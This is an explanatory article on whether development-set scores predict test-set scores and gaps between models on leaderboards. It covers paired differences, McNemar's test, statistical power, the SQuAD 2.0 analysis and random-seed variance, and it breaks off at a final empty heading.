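# Whether validation-set performance predicts test-set performance and model differences on public leaderboards

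## Development sets, test sets and paired differences

In machine learning, a development set, often called a validation set, is labelled data that developers use to compare candidate models while they build them. A test set is labelled data that they hold back until the end to measure the model they chose. When developers pick a model's settings, they expect a model that beats its rivals on the development set to beat them on new data too. People rely on the same expectation when they conclude that the top entry on a public leaderboard, a ranked table of models' scores on a shared test set, is the best model.

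The expectation that validation performance predicts test performance can mean that a model's score will stay the same, that several models will keep their order, or that the difference in score between two particular models will hold. One of these can fail while the others hold. When two models have close scores, the difference between them is also more subject to chance than it appears from the scores alone.

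### Dividing the data

A model learns from a training set, which pairs inputs with correct answers. Its score on those items is a poor guide to its ability because it may have memorised them, so developers score each version on a separate development (validation) set. Every change to the inputs, the type of model or the training method produces a new candidate, and developers choose among the candidates by their validation results, not their training results, as O'Reilly's *Offline Evaluation Mechanisms* explains.

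Choosing has a cost. Out of fifty candidates, the one with the highest development score is probably good, but it probably also had some luck with those particular items, and its score then overstates what it can do. A test set gives a figure free of that luck, though only as long as nobody has used it for choosing. (The names are not quite settled. StatLect's *training validation and test samples* warns that some authors write "validation sample" for what most others would call the test sample.)

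The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading-comprehension benchmark with separate training, development and test sets. A model receives a Wikipedia passage and a question, and must mark the answer in the passage or, in version 2.0, recognise that the passage contains none. Naver's *SQuAD* page lists 130,319 training questions, 11,873 development questions and 8,862 test questions for version 2.0. Anyone can download the training and development questions, but the organisers keep the test questions, and teams submit their programs instead of their answers. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains that a team first gets its code running on the public development set, and the organisers then rerun the same job with the hidden test set in its place.

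SQuAD's organisers say on its home page that they withhold the test set "to preserve the integrity of test results". A team that had the labels could train on them, or try hundreds of variants in private and submit only the one that happened to score best. Keeping the test set secret prevents both, but each returned score still reveals a little about the hidden items. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the same set, a problem that Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) discusses for machine learning competitions in general. Kaggle, the largest host of such competitions, shows scores on a public split during the contest and bases the final ranking on separate data that it uses only once (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

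### Scores, order and differences

Suppose three models have these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 75% |
| B | 79% | 72% |
| C | 74% | 67% |

Every model scored seven points lower on the test set than on the development set, so a developer who promised a customer 82% based on the development score promised too much. The development set still ranked the models in the same order as the test set and predicted the difference between any two of them to the percentage point. A developer who used it to choose A over B therefore chose the better model and knew how much better it was. A test set with somewhat harder questions could produce this pattern.

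A model's validation-test gap is its development score minus its test score. A's lead over B on the development set, minus its lead on the test set, equals A's gap minus B's gap. The lead is therefore the same on both sets whenever the two models have equal gaps, whether those gaps are zero or twenty points. The order reverses only when the leader's gap exceeds the other model's by more than the leader's development lead. If A had fallen to 71% on the test set, its gap would have been eleven points against B's seven, and its three-point development lead would have become a one-point deficit.

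The reverse is also possible. Suppose two models score 80.0% and 79.8% on the development set, then 79.7% and 79.9% on the test set. The development scores predicted each model's test accuracy to within 0.3 points, but they ranked the wrong model first.

On real benchmarks, model rankings seem to carry over between datasets more reliably than scores do. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets, while model rankings do "to a surprising degree". *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that differences between models on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard also carried over, with a correlation of 0.99 between development and test data. But a correlation across a whole leaderboard depends heavily on pairs of models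 with very different scores. A developer is usually choosing between two models with similar scores, and the chance error in that single difference matters a great deal.

### The paired difference

When two models answer the same items, four outcomes are possible for each item. Card and colleagues give this illustration, with a new model and an old one:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
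| New model right | 60% | 6% |
| New model wrong | 4% | 30% |

The new model is right on 66% of the items and the old one on 64%. Write p10 for the share that only the new model gets right (0.06) and p01 for the share that only the old model gets right (0.04). The paired difference is

d = p10 − p01 = 0.02.

It does not depend on the 60% or the 30%. These add up to the agreement rate, the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 90% here.

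To see how far chance could move d, give each item a value: +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, 0 if they agree. The average of these values is d. The average of their squares is p10 + p01, since both +1 and −1 square to 1. The variance of a single item's value is therefore p10 + p01 − d², and the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give, is

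SE = √((p10 + p01 − d²) / n)

for n items. With 500 items this comes to 1.4 points, and with 2,000 items to 0.7. A two-point lead on 500 items is thus less than one and a half standard errors from nothing.

Suppose the development and test sets each hold 500 items from the same source, and the new model's true advantage is two points. Each set estimates d with its own error of 1.4 points, so the two estimates typically differ by √2 times as much, or 2.0 points. A developer can therefore see a lead of two points on the development set and a lead of zero or four points on the test set even when nothing has gone wrong.

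Without pairing, the standard error would be larger. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 items, the per-item variances would add, 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.455, and the standard error would be 3.0 points. Matching the paired precision would take nearly 2,300 items per model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier, but the same gap on the same exam is better evidence of a real difference. Pairing removes the effect of drawing easy or hard items because both models answer the same ones. The paired variance is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice the covariance of the models' scores, which grows as the models get more of the same items right and wrong. At a fixed two-point difference, raising the agreement rate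 from 90% to 97.5% halves the standard error, as quadrupling the number of items would.

How much two models agree depends on which models are compared. Across many language-model benchmarks, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about that of a single model's score, which is a × (1 − a) at accuracy a. For models near 65% accuracy, that implies agreement of only about 77%, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of two, compared with four and a half in Card and colleagues' illustration. Agreement is this low partly because a language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference for models near 50% accuracy at 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing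 and averaging.

### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for two models on the same right-or-wrong items is McNemar's. It starts from the supposition that the models are equally good, in which case each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. Let b be the number of items that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old model gets right. The statistic is

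χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

or, in shares, n × d² / (p10 + p01). At the customary 5% level, a value above 3.84 counts as significant. In the illustration with 500 items, b is 30 and c is 20, which gives 100/50 = 2.0, short of the mark. With 2,000 items and the same percentages, b is 120 and c is 80, and the statistic rises to 8.0.

Two refinements are common for small counts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute value of b − c before squaring. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version. This version treats the disagreements as tosses of a fair coin and computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 with probability 0.20.

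Differences of this size regularly determine rank on a leaderboard. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests AI agents on 268 questions that require them to identify an entity, look up facts about it and calculate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test gave no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.243). Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was clearly significant.

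A leaderboard involves many such comparisons at once, which makes false positives more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19% of the runs. The paper then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and three did after it.

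### Power, and why small sets exaggerate

A significance test can also miss a real difference between two models. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects such a difference. Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They assume a true difference and an agreement rate between the models, draw an artificial test set of n items with those properties, and run McNemar's test on it. They repeat this many times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

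If two models agree on 90% of items and one has a true advantage of two points, a comparison on 500 items has a power of about 0.25. A developer with the better model would therefore fail to show a statistically significant difference about three times out of four. With 2,000 items the power is nearly 0.80, the level that researchers conventionally regard as adequate. A comparison on 500 items would also have enough power if the true advantage were four points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of items.

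The quarter of 500-item experiments that reach significance overstate the difference between the models. The models disagree on about 50 items, and for McNemar's statistic to pass 3.84, one model must get at least 14 more of them right than the other, a lead of 2.8 points. The true advantage is two points, so only an overestimate can be significant. Card and colleagues calculate that significant results here exaggerate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a two-point advantage is reported as nearly four. With 2,000 items, a lead of about 1.4 points is enough, most experiments reach significance, and the factor falls to 1.1. When power is very low, a significant result may even favour the worse model.

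A team that adopts a change because it gave a significant gain on a small development set should expect a smaller gain on the test set, even if both sets come from the same source and nobody has tuned anything. Choosing a change for its significant gain favors gains that were inflated by chance, so the smaller test gain does not necessarily mean the benchmark has failed.

Small test sets were common among the benchmarks that Card and colleagues examined. GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks that was a standard yardstick at the time. For each task they estimated the smallest difference that a comparison with the best model could detect with 80% power, and set it beside the average gain in papers that claimed a new record (all differences in percentage points):

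| Task | Test items | Detectable, unpaired | Detectable, paired | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 2.40 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 5,463 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 9,796 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was much smaller than the test set could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimate that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements across GLUE came from comparisons with adequate power. They had to rely on estimates because most of the papers published no significance test, and they inferred the agreement rates from a regression on ten other models. The gap on MRPC and SST-2 is too large to be explained by errors in these estimates.

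### Question-level differences and grouped questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this reasoning to language models. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool and aims to estimate the score a model would get on the whole pool. His main advice for comparing two models is to subtract their scores question by question and compute the standard error from those differences, not from the two overall averages. The method also works for graded scores, where a 2x2 table does not apply. He recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

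In an invented example from his paper, a model named Dreadnought beats its rival Galleon by about three points on each of two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third, a mathematics test. Dreadnought's two wins are indistinguishable from noise, though most readers would pick it on these scores. The mathematics test, however, has 5,000 questions, and the paired analysis puts Galleon's lead there between 1.2 and 3.8 points.

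Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is at least 7.85 times the variance of the question-level difference, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. The formula gives 1,954 questions for Card and colleagues' illustration, which has a variance of 0.0996 and a difference of 0.02, in line with their simulation. It gives 969 for Miller's own example, a three-point difference under assumptions he calls reasonable, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That looks like a minimum, because detecting a two-point difference between language models near 65% accuracy would take about 4,500 questions if Wang's rule for the variance holds.

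These formulas all treat questions as independent, which they often are not. A reading-comprehension benchmark may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will miss several together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the two questions' scores tend to rise and fall together. On DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model's score was three times the unclustered one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. A version for paired differences uses the question-level differences in place of the scores. Clustering presumably increases the error less in that version, because a hard passage lowers both models' scores, but it may still matter because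 one model may be better at a whole passage.

Miller's correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used grade-school mathematics problems that come in many variants of each template. A model's score on 100 problems varied from draw to draw by 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to Miller's correction, raised that to 85%, still below the intended 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize Miller's formulas more broadly. In their simulations with 100 questions or fewer, the standard formulas gave error bars that were too narrow for single scores, grouped questions and paired comparisons.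 They recommend Bayesian intervals instead, but do not object to Miller's approach for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions.

### Four causes of failure

Standard errors, McNemar's test and power calculations address only sampling noise, one of four reasons why a development result may not carry over to a test set. Adding more items reduces sampling noise but does not by itself address the other three.

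- Sampling noise is the chance variation in a score or a difference that arises because a data set contains only a limited sample of the items it might have contained.
- Adaptive overfitting is score inflation that comes from choosing or changing models repeatedly in response to scores on the same data.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the development data and the one that produced the test data, such as a change in who wrote the questions.
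- Contamination is the presence of evaluation items or their answers in a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recall.

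## The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard: 144 models scored on both sets

Card and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a development set predicts the difference between two models. They compared 144 models, pair by pair, on both the development set and the hidden test set of SQuAD 2.0. A power calculation needs an assumed difference and agreement rate, and the development set is often the best source for both, so they wanted to know whether the values found there hold on the test set.

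### The task and the score

In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its passage, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that best fitted the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions and had to make sure each passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whales without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A model that picks the best-fitting phrase might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", but the correct response is to abstain.

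Exact match is the percentage of questions on which a model's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers. On an unanswerable question, abstaining counts as right and any other response as wrong. Since every answer is either right or wrong, two models' results fit the 2x2 table of McNemar's test. About half of the development and test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains would score 50.1% on the development set and 48.9% on the test set.

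The two sets have the same origin. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the data by Wikipedia article, with 35 articles in the development set and 28 in the test set, and the same procedure produced the questions for both. Distribution shift should therefore be small. They also published exact-match scores for three early models on both sets:

| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| BNA | 59.8% | 59.2% |
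| DocQA | 61.9% | 59.3% |
| DocQA + ELMo | 65.1% | 63.4% |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the gaps between them changed. DocQA's lead over BNA fell from 2.1 points on the validation set to 0.1 on the test set, while the lead of DocQA + ELMo (the same model with pretrained word representations) over plain DocQA grew from 3.2 points to 4.1.

Sampling noise alone would rarely cause a two-point drop on sets this large. If Wang's rule for the variance of a paired difference holds for these older models, the two sets' estimates of the difference between two models should typically differ by about 0.7 points. One possible reason for the larger drop is that Rajpurkar and colleagues used the development set to tune each model's threshold for abstaining. The grouping of questions by article seems a more likely reason, because a single threshold leaves little room for overfitting,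 whereas each article supplies more than 300 related questions.

### Pairwise results on both sets

Many teams left their development-set predictions visible on CodaLab, the platform that runs SQuAD submissions. The SQuAD organisers gave Card and colleagues pairwise agreement statistics for these teams' models on both the development and test sets.

Card and colleagues then removed seven submissions, leaving 144 models. Six had scored below 50% exact match on the test set, roughly what a program gets by always abstaining, which suggested a bug or a wrong setting. The seventh scored more than 20 points higher on the development set than on the test set, and they thought it had probably been trained on the development set.

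Across pairs of these models, differences in score and rates of agreement on the development set each had a correlation above 0.99 with their test-set counterparts. The only reported exception is that pairs with low agreement on the development set tended to agree slightly more on the test set. This makes the power look a little too low, which is a safe error for planning.

A high correlation does not show that differences keep their size, because the correlation would be perfect even if every lead halved on the test set. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) plotted development F1 against test F1 for over 100 models from the older SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with an accepted one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.97, so a ten-point difference on one set went with a difference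 of about 9.7 points on the other.

### Predicting which submissions would win

Card and colleagues followed the correlation with a more demanding check. They went through the submissions in order of date and compared each with the best model so far. From the development set they took the newcomer's lead and its agreement rate with that model, and calculated the power of a comparison on the test set. Then they looked at whether the newcomer really was significantly better there. The first submission had nothing to beat, which leaves 143:

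| Power, judged by development results | Significantly better on test set | Not significantly better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Below 80% | 3 | 121 | 124 |

Fourteen of 19 is 74%, which Card and colleagues call consistent with the expected 80%. It is, but with only 19 cases, it is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. There is also reason to expect a rate above 80%, because 80% power was the minimum for inclusion, and a submission with a large lead would have had power close to 100%. If the average power of the 19 had been 90%, five or more failures would have happened by chance only about 4% of the time.

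The shortfall may therefore be real, and selection would explain it. The 19 submissions qualified because they had large leads on the development set. Chance probably inflated those leads, but the power calculation treats each one as entirely real.

The method correctly expected 121 submissions to fall short, but most of these cases were easy to predict without a power calculation because the vast majority of submissions were significantly worse than the best model at the time. Always predicting failure would have been right in 126 of 143 cases but would have missed all 17 real improvements. Predictions from the development results were right in 135 cases and identified 14 of the improvements.

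The three improvements that they missed were each beaten by newer submissions within five days, whereas the other significant improvements were generally well spaced over time.

### What the correlation leaves open

The 144 models form 10,296 pairs, which sounds like a great deal of evidence. But the pairs are not independent, and for differences in accuracy they add nothing to the 144 models' own scores. Let x and y be a model's development and test scores. For models i and j, the two differences are xᵢ − xⱼ and yᵢ − yⱼ. Summed over all pairs, with each pair counted in both directions, their products come to

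Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) = 2n Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ),

where n is the number of models and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. The same factor of 2n appears in both variances and cancels. The correlation across pairs is then exactly the correlation between the models' development scores and their test scores. The first figure of 0.99 therefore means that good models on one set were good models on the other.

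Agreement rates add some information beyond accuracy, because two models with given scores can agree more or less often. But they also follow accuracy closely. Card and colleagues predicted agreement on SQuAD 2.0 from the weaker model's accuracy and the difference in accuracy between the two models. Their prediction accounted for 94% of the variation, although they fitted it to only 14 comparisons. Part of the second correlation therefore probably reflects the first.

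The models also ranged from little more than 50% exact match to over 90%, and a wide spread of scores raises a correlation. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) gives a small example from a competition on detecting harmful posts in German. The team estimated its systems' scores by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Across 24 results from four subtasks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the test scores. Within one subtask, however, the correlation was −0.61, so systems with higher estimates tended to get lower test scores.

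If the SQuAD 2.0 models' scores had a standard deviation of eight points, which is plausible given their range, a correlation of exactly 0.99 between validation and test scores would leave a typical error of 1.6 points in the predicted difference between two models. That error hardly matters for models 15 points apart, but in May 2020 the best model on the leaderboard led the second by 0.15 points.

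For two models near the top, sampling noise is a better guide to whether a lead will hold. Card and colleagues' formula implies that such models agree on about 96.5% of questions. On sets of this size, the lead on one set should typically differ from the lead on the other by 0.26 points. A model that leads by 0.15 points on the development set would also lead on the test set about seven times in ten. The development lead would have to be about 0.43 points for 95% confidence that the order will hold. These figures are optimistic because they ignore tuning and treat questions about the same article as independent.

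Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used question-level results from the same leaderboard to compare how 115 submissions ranked on the development and test sets. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.953. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so about 2.3% of pairs, or roughly 150 out of 6,555, were in opposite order on the two sets. The rankings therefore agree very well overall, but the reversals are presumably mostly between models with close scores, so the development set is a less reliable guide for choosing between those models.

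Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a ranking that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. On small samples of development questions, this ranking predicted the test ranking better than plain accuracy did. On the full sets it had no advantage (a tau of 0.950), because SQuAD 2.0 is large enough that a more sophisticated way of scoring the same questions adds little.

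The selection of submissions also matters, because Card and colleagues could include only teams that had left their development predictions visible. It is hard to say how the other teams would have changed the result. I expect that leaving out models never submitted to a leaderboard has a larger effect.

A team may try dozens of variants of a model and submit only one, so the leaderboard doesn't include the variants it discarded. Developers mostly choose among such variants, which are closer to each other in quality than rival teams' finished models. If every team submits the variant with the best development score, every submission's development score is a little inflated. This inflation cancels out when submissions are compared, as long as it is about equal for each.

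The seventh exclusion removed a submission of the kind the method cannot handle. If Card and colleagues had kept it, it would have formed 144 more pairs, most of them wrong by about 20 points. They were right to remove it if the aim was to describe honest submissions. But they identified it by its test score, which a developer with only development results cannot do. They would also have kept a model that gained ten points by training on the development set.

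Such submissions are rare, but there are others. In the SQuAD 1.1 data, Miller and colleagues found three models far from the line, all trained directly on the development set. The organisers of SQuAD 2.0 filtered out overfit submissions before Rodriguez and colleagues compared the two rankings.

Rodriguez and colleagues' work suggests one way to detect an inflated development score without a test set. Some development questions have faulty official answers, and nearly all models get these wrong. A model that reproduces the faulty answers has probably been exposed to them. ARSG-BERT, which Rodriguez and colleagues label as overfit, did well even on the group of questions most prone to such faults.

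### Inflated scores on either side

Card and colleagues say development results can be used in this way only if the two sets come from the same distribution and nothing, such as training on the development set, has inflated the development scores. They add that the error can go in either direction, depending on which model's score is inflated.

If two models agree on 96.5% of questions and the new one is truly 0.3 points better, a comparison on SQuAD 2.0's test set has about 32% power to detect the difference. If heavy tuning has raised the new model's development score by half a point, its lead looks like 0.8 points and the calculated power is 98%. The team then goes ahead with a comparison that will probably not find a significant difference.

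If the older model has the inflated score instead, a new model that is truly 0.8 points better could appear to lead by only 0.3, and the team may abandon a comparison that it would almost certainly have won. This case is easy to overlook because a developer who is careful with a new model has no control over how someone else tuned the baseline.

Their remedy is to combine the development estimate with a reasonable prior expectation, such as the size of past improvements. If the top score on a benchmark usually rises by half a point and a new model leads by three points on the development set, some of that lead is probably not real. This helps only with implausibly large leads, because half a point of inflation looks like ordinary progress.

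### How small the gains were in 2020

Half a point was in fact about the size of improvement to expect on SQuAD 2.0 at the time. The 14 significant improvements in the leaderboard's history averaged 2.23 points, but gains shrink as scores rise. Card and colleagues fitted a line to past improvements to predict the next one from the current best score, and did the same for the GLUE tasks. The table sets these predictions beside the smallest difference that a paired comparison could detect with 80% power, and beside the leading model's margin over the runner-up in May 2020 (all in percentage points):

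| Task | Detectable difference | Predicted next gain | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 5.26 | −1.17 | 0.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.8 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched (inference) | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
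| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

A margin can be negative because the model with the best overall GLUE score did not lead on every task. QNLI was the only task where the predicted gain, or the leader's margin, was large enough to detect reliably. QQP fell slightly short, even with 390,965 test items.

The predictions are rough. The fitted lines account for about two thirds of the variation in past gains, and the predicted gain on WNLI is negative, which is impossible for a new record. The average past claims are larger on several tasks (3.89 points on RTE, for example), but they include the large early gains from models such as BERT, the language model that set the standard in 2018. Only about 37% of the claimed improvements on GLUE were as large as the detectable difference.

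Small margins are still common. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard, 80% power at the 5% level, to language model leaderboards. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 displayed pairwise rankings did not meet it. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models did not.

### Other leaderboards

No one appears to have repeated Card and colleagues' pairwise analysis on another leaderboard with question-level results for both sets. Rodriguez and colleagues came closest, but they also used SQuAD 2.0. They point out the main obstacle, which is that often only the organisers have every model's response to every question. Card and colleagues had suggested that leaderboard owners publish all submissions' development predictions, but such a study would also need the test predictions.

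Studies that compare overall scores or ranks are easier to find, but their results vary more. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for AI agents with public and hidden scenarios. Teams' public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 in the planning track. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero, and one team moved by eight places. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few teams, but the execution result is far from SQuAD's.

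BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, is a closer parallel because it has a public development set and a hidden test set. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) compared the development and test rankings of the 30 systems with the best test scores and found a Kendall's tau of 0.664. About one pair in six changed order, compared with one in 43 on SQuAD 2.0. The two rates are not directly comparable because the BIRD rate covers only the top systems, which have similar scores, but it may be more realistic for a developer choosing among strong candidates.

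Zhou and colleagues also estimate that about 37% of the official answers in BIRD's development set are wrong. Under their model of the resulting noise, the two rankings should have had a tau of only 0.41 if the test set were clean. They suggest that the test set may contain similar errors. If so, the same systems would gain points on both sets for matching wrong answers, and comparing development and test scores would not reveal the problem.

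The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Their calculation assumes the worst case for every faulty question, which exaggerates the noise and makes the expected agreement too low, and they accept that this could explain the discrepancy. But the same thing could happen on any benchmark whose development and test sets share an origin, including SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 development questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer. If the test set has the same fault, a model that wrongly abstains on such questions gains credit on both sets, which makes its development score a better predictor of its test score.

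## Repeated training runs of one model

The correlation of 0.99 that Card and colleagues found on SQuAD 2.0 came from models with different designs and very different scores. When models share a design, training data and settings, and differ only in their random seed (the number that determines every random choice a training program makes), their development scores predict poorly, and sometimes not at all, which model will do best on the test set.

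### What a random seed changes

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training examples come in a random order, and image models usually train on randomly flipped, shifted or partly masked copies of each picture. When van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models for *PolyPythias*, the random seed set the initial weights and the order of the data.

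It makes little difference which of these random elements changes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier thousands of times for 64 epochs (passes through the training data). When he varied only the initial weights, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when he varied everything. In longer runs, he multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and kept the seed the same. This small change was enough to make the altered and unaltered networks disagree on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two networks with entirely different seeds (5.19%).

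Whether some of those networks are really better is a separate question. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) covers 2,100 runs that trained BERT on four GLUE tasks, varying only the seeds within each task, and concludes that some initial weights work well across several tasks. It also reports much better validation scores from repeating the training many times and keeping the best run. This strategy is sensible if seeds differ in quality, but otherwise it only selects the run that was luckiest on the validation items.

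### The best of 50 runs

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested this strategy on seven tasks in which a model labels the words of a sentence, for example as names or events. They trained the same network 100,000 times on each task, with identical code and settings. They then randomly divided the runs into two groups of 50,000 and compared the groups as if they were different approaches.

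For each of 1,000 comparisons, they took 50 runs from each group, picked the one with the best development score, and compared the two winners on the test set. They used a bootstrap test, which resamples the test items many times to estimate how often chance would produce a difference that large. At the 5% level, two identical approaches should differ significantly in about 5% of comparisons.

| Task | Rank correlation, development and test | Significant, single runs | Significant, best of 50 |
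|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, entities | 0.153 | 29.0% | 24.9% |
| ACE 2005, events | 0.241 | 34.5% | 29.1% |
| CoNLL 2000, phrases | 0.262 | 18.4% | 15.8% |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 0.234 | 31.0% | 21.7% |
| CoNLL 2003, German names | 0.422 | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| GermEval 2014, German names | 0.333 | 26.8% | 16.7% |
| TempEval 3, events | −0.017 | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Choosing the best of 50 runs gave a lower false-positive rate than training each approach once, but the rate stayed well above 5% on most tasks. On English names, it levelled off after 40 to 50 runs per approach and was still 21% with 100.

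The rank correlations explain why selection helped so little. On the ACE events task, 95% of the paired winners were within 1.29 F1 points of each other on the development set, while on the test set 95% were within 3.73 points. A developer comparing two such models on the development set cannot tell which will score higher on the test set.

### Two models, not two methods

These errors come from concluding that the method behind the winning model is better, not from the bootstrap test itself. The test addresses whether one trained model would beat another on more data of the same kind, and the answer may well be yes. Runs of the same network can end up with better or worse weights, and a test with enough items will detect the difference.

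Reimers and Gurevych give an example with two runs of approach A, both of which score 78% on the development set. The first has a true accuracy of 80%, so chance lowered its score by two points, while the second has a true accuracy of 76%, so chance raised its score by two. On the test set they score 81% and 75%. If approach B's best run scores 79%, A looks better or worse than B depending on which of the tied runs its developers submit.

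The same problem affects published comparisons. In earlier work, Reimers and Gurevych used different seeds to retrain two well-known systems for recognizing English names. One scored between 89.88% and 91.00%, and the other between 90.19% and 90.81%, so either could have scored higher in a comparison of single runs.

They propose comparing groups of runs. With 25 runs per side and a t-test on the average test scores, the false-positive rate fell to 4.6–5.2% on all seven tasks. They recommend that competitions ask each team for at least six runs with different seeds. They also recommend making the development set about as large as the test set, because developers often keep it small to save data for training.

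### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Jordan asked whether training runs with high scores actually produce better models. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best runs exceeded 95%, which means they made over 10% fewer errors than average.

He then split the test images into two halves of 5,000, using the first as a validation set and the second as a test set. The top quarter of runs on the first half averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, those top runs had been about a quarter of a point above average on the first half, so nearly all of their advantage disappeared. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

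Jordan's explanation is that the runs make approximately independent errors. Some images are more likely to be misclassified than others, but a run that gets one image right is no more likely than other runs to get a different image right. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

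A run's score is then like the result of tossing 10,000 coins, each with its own bias. If image i has error probability εᵢ, the variance of the test error is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess in variance, he estimated that the runs' true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The estimate was 0.034 points for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

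### When a lucky seed carries over

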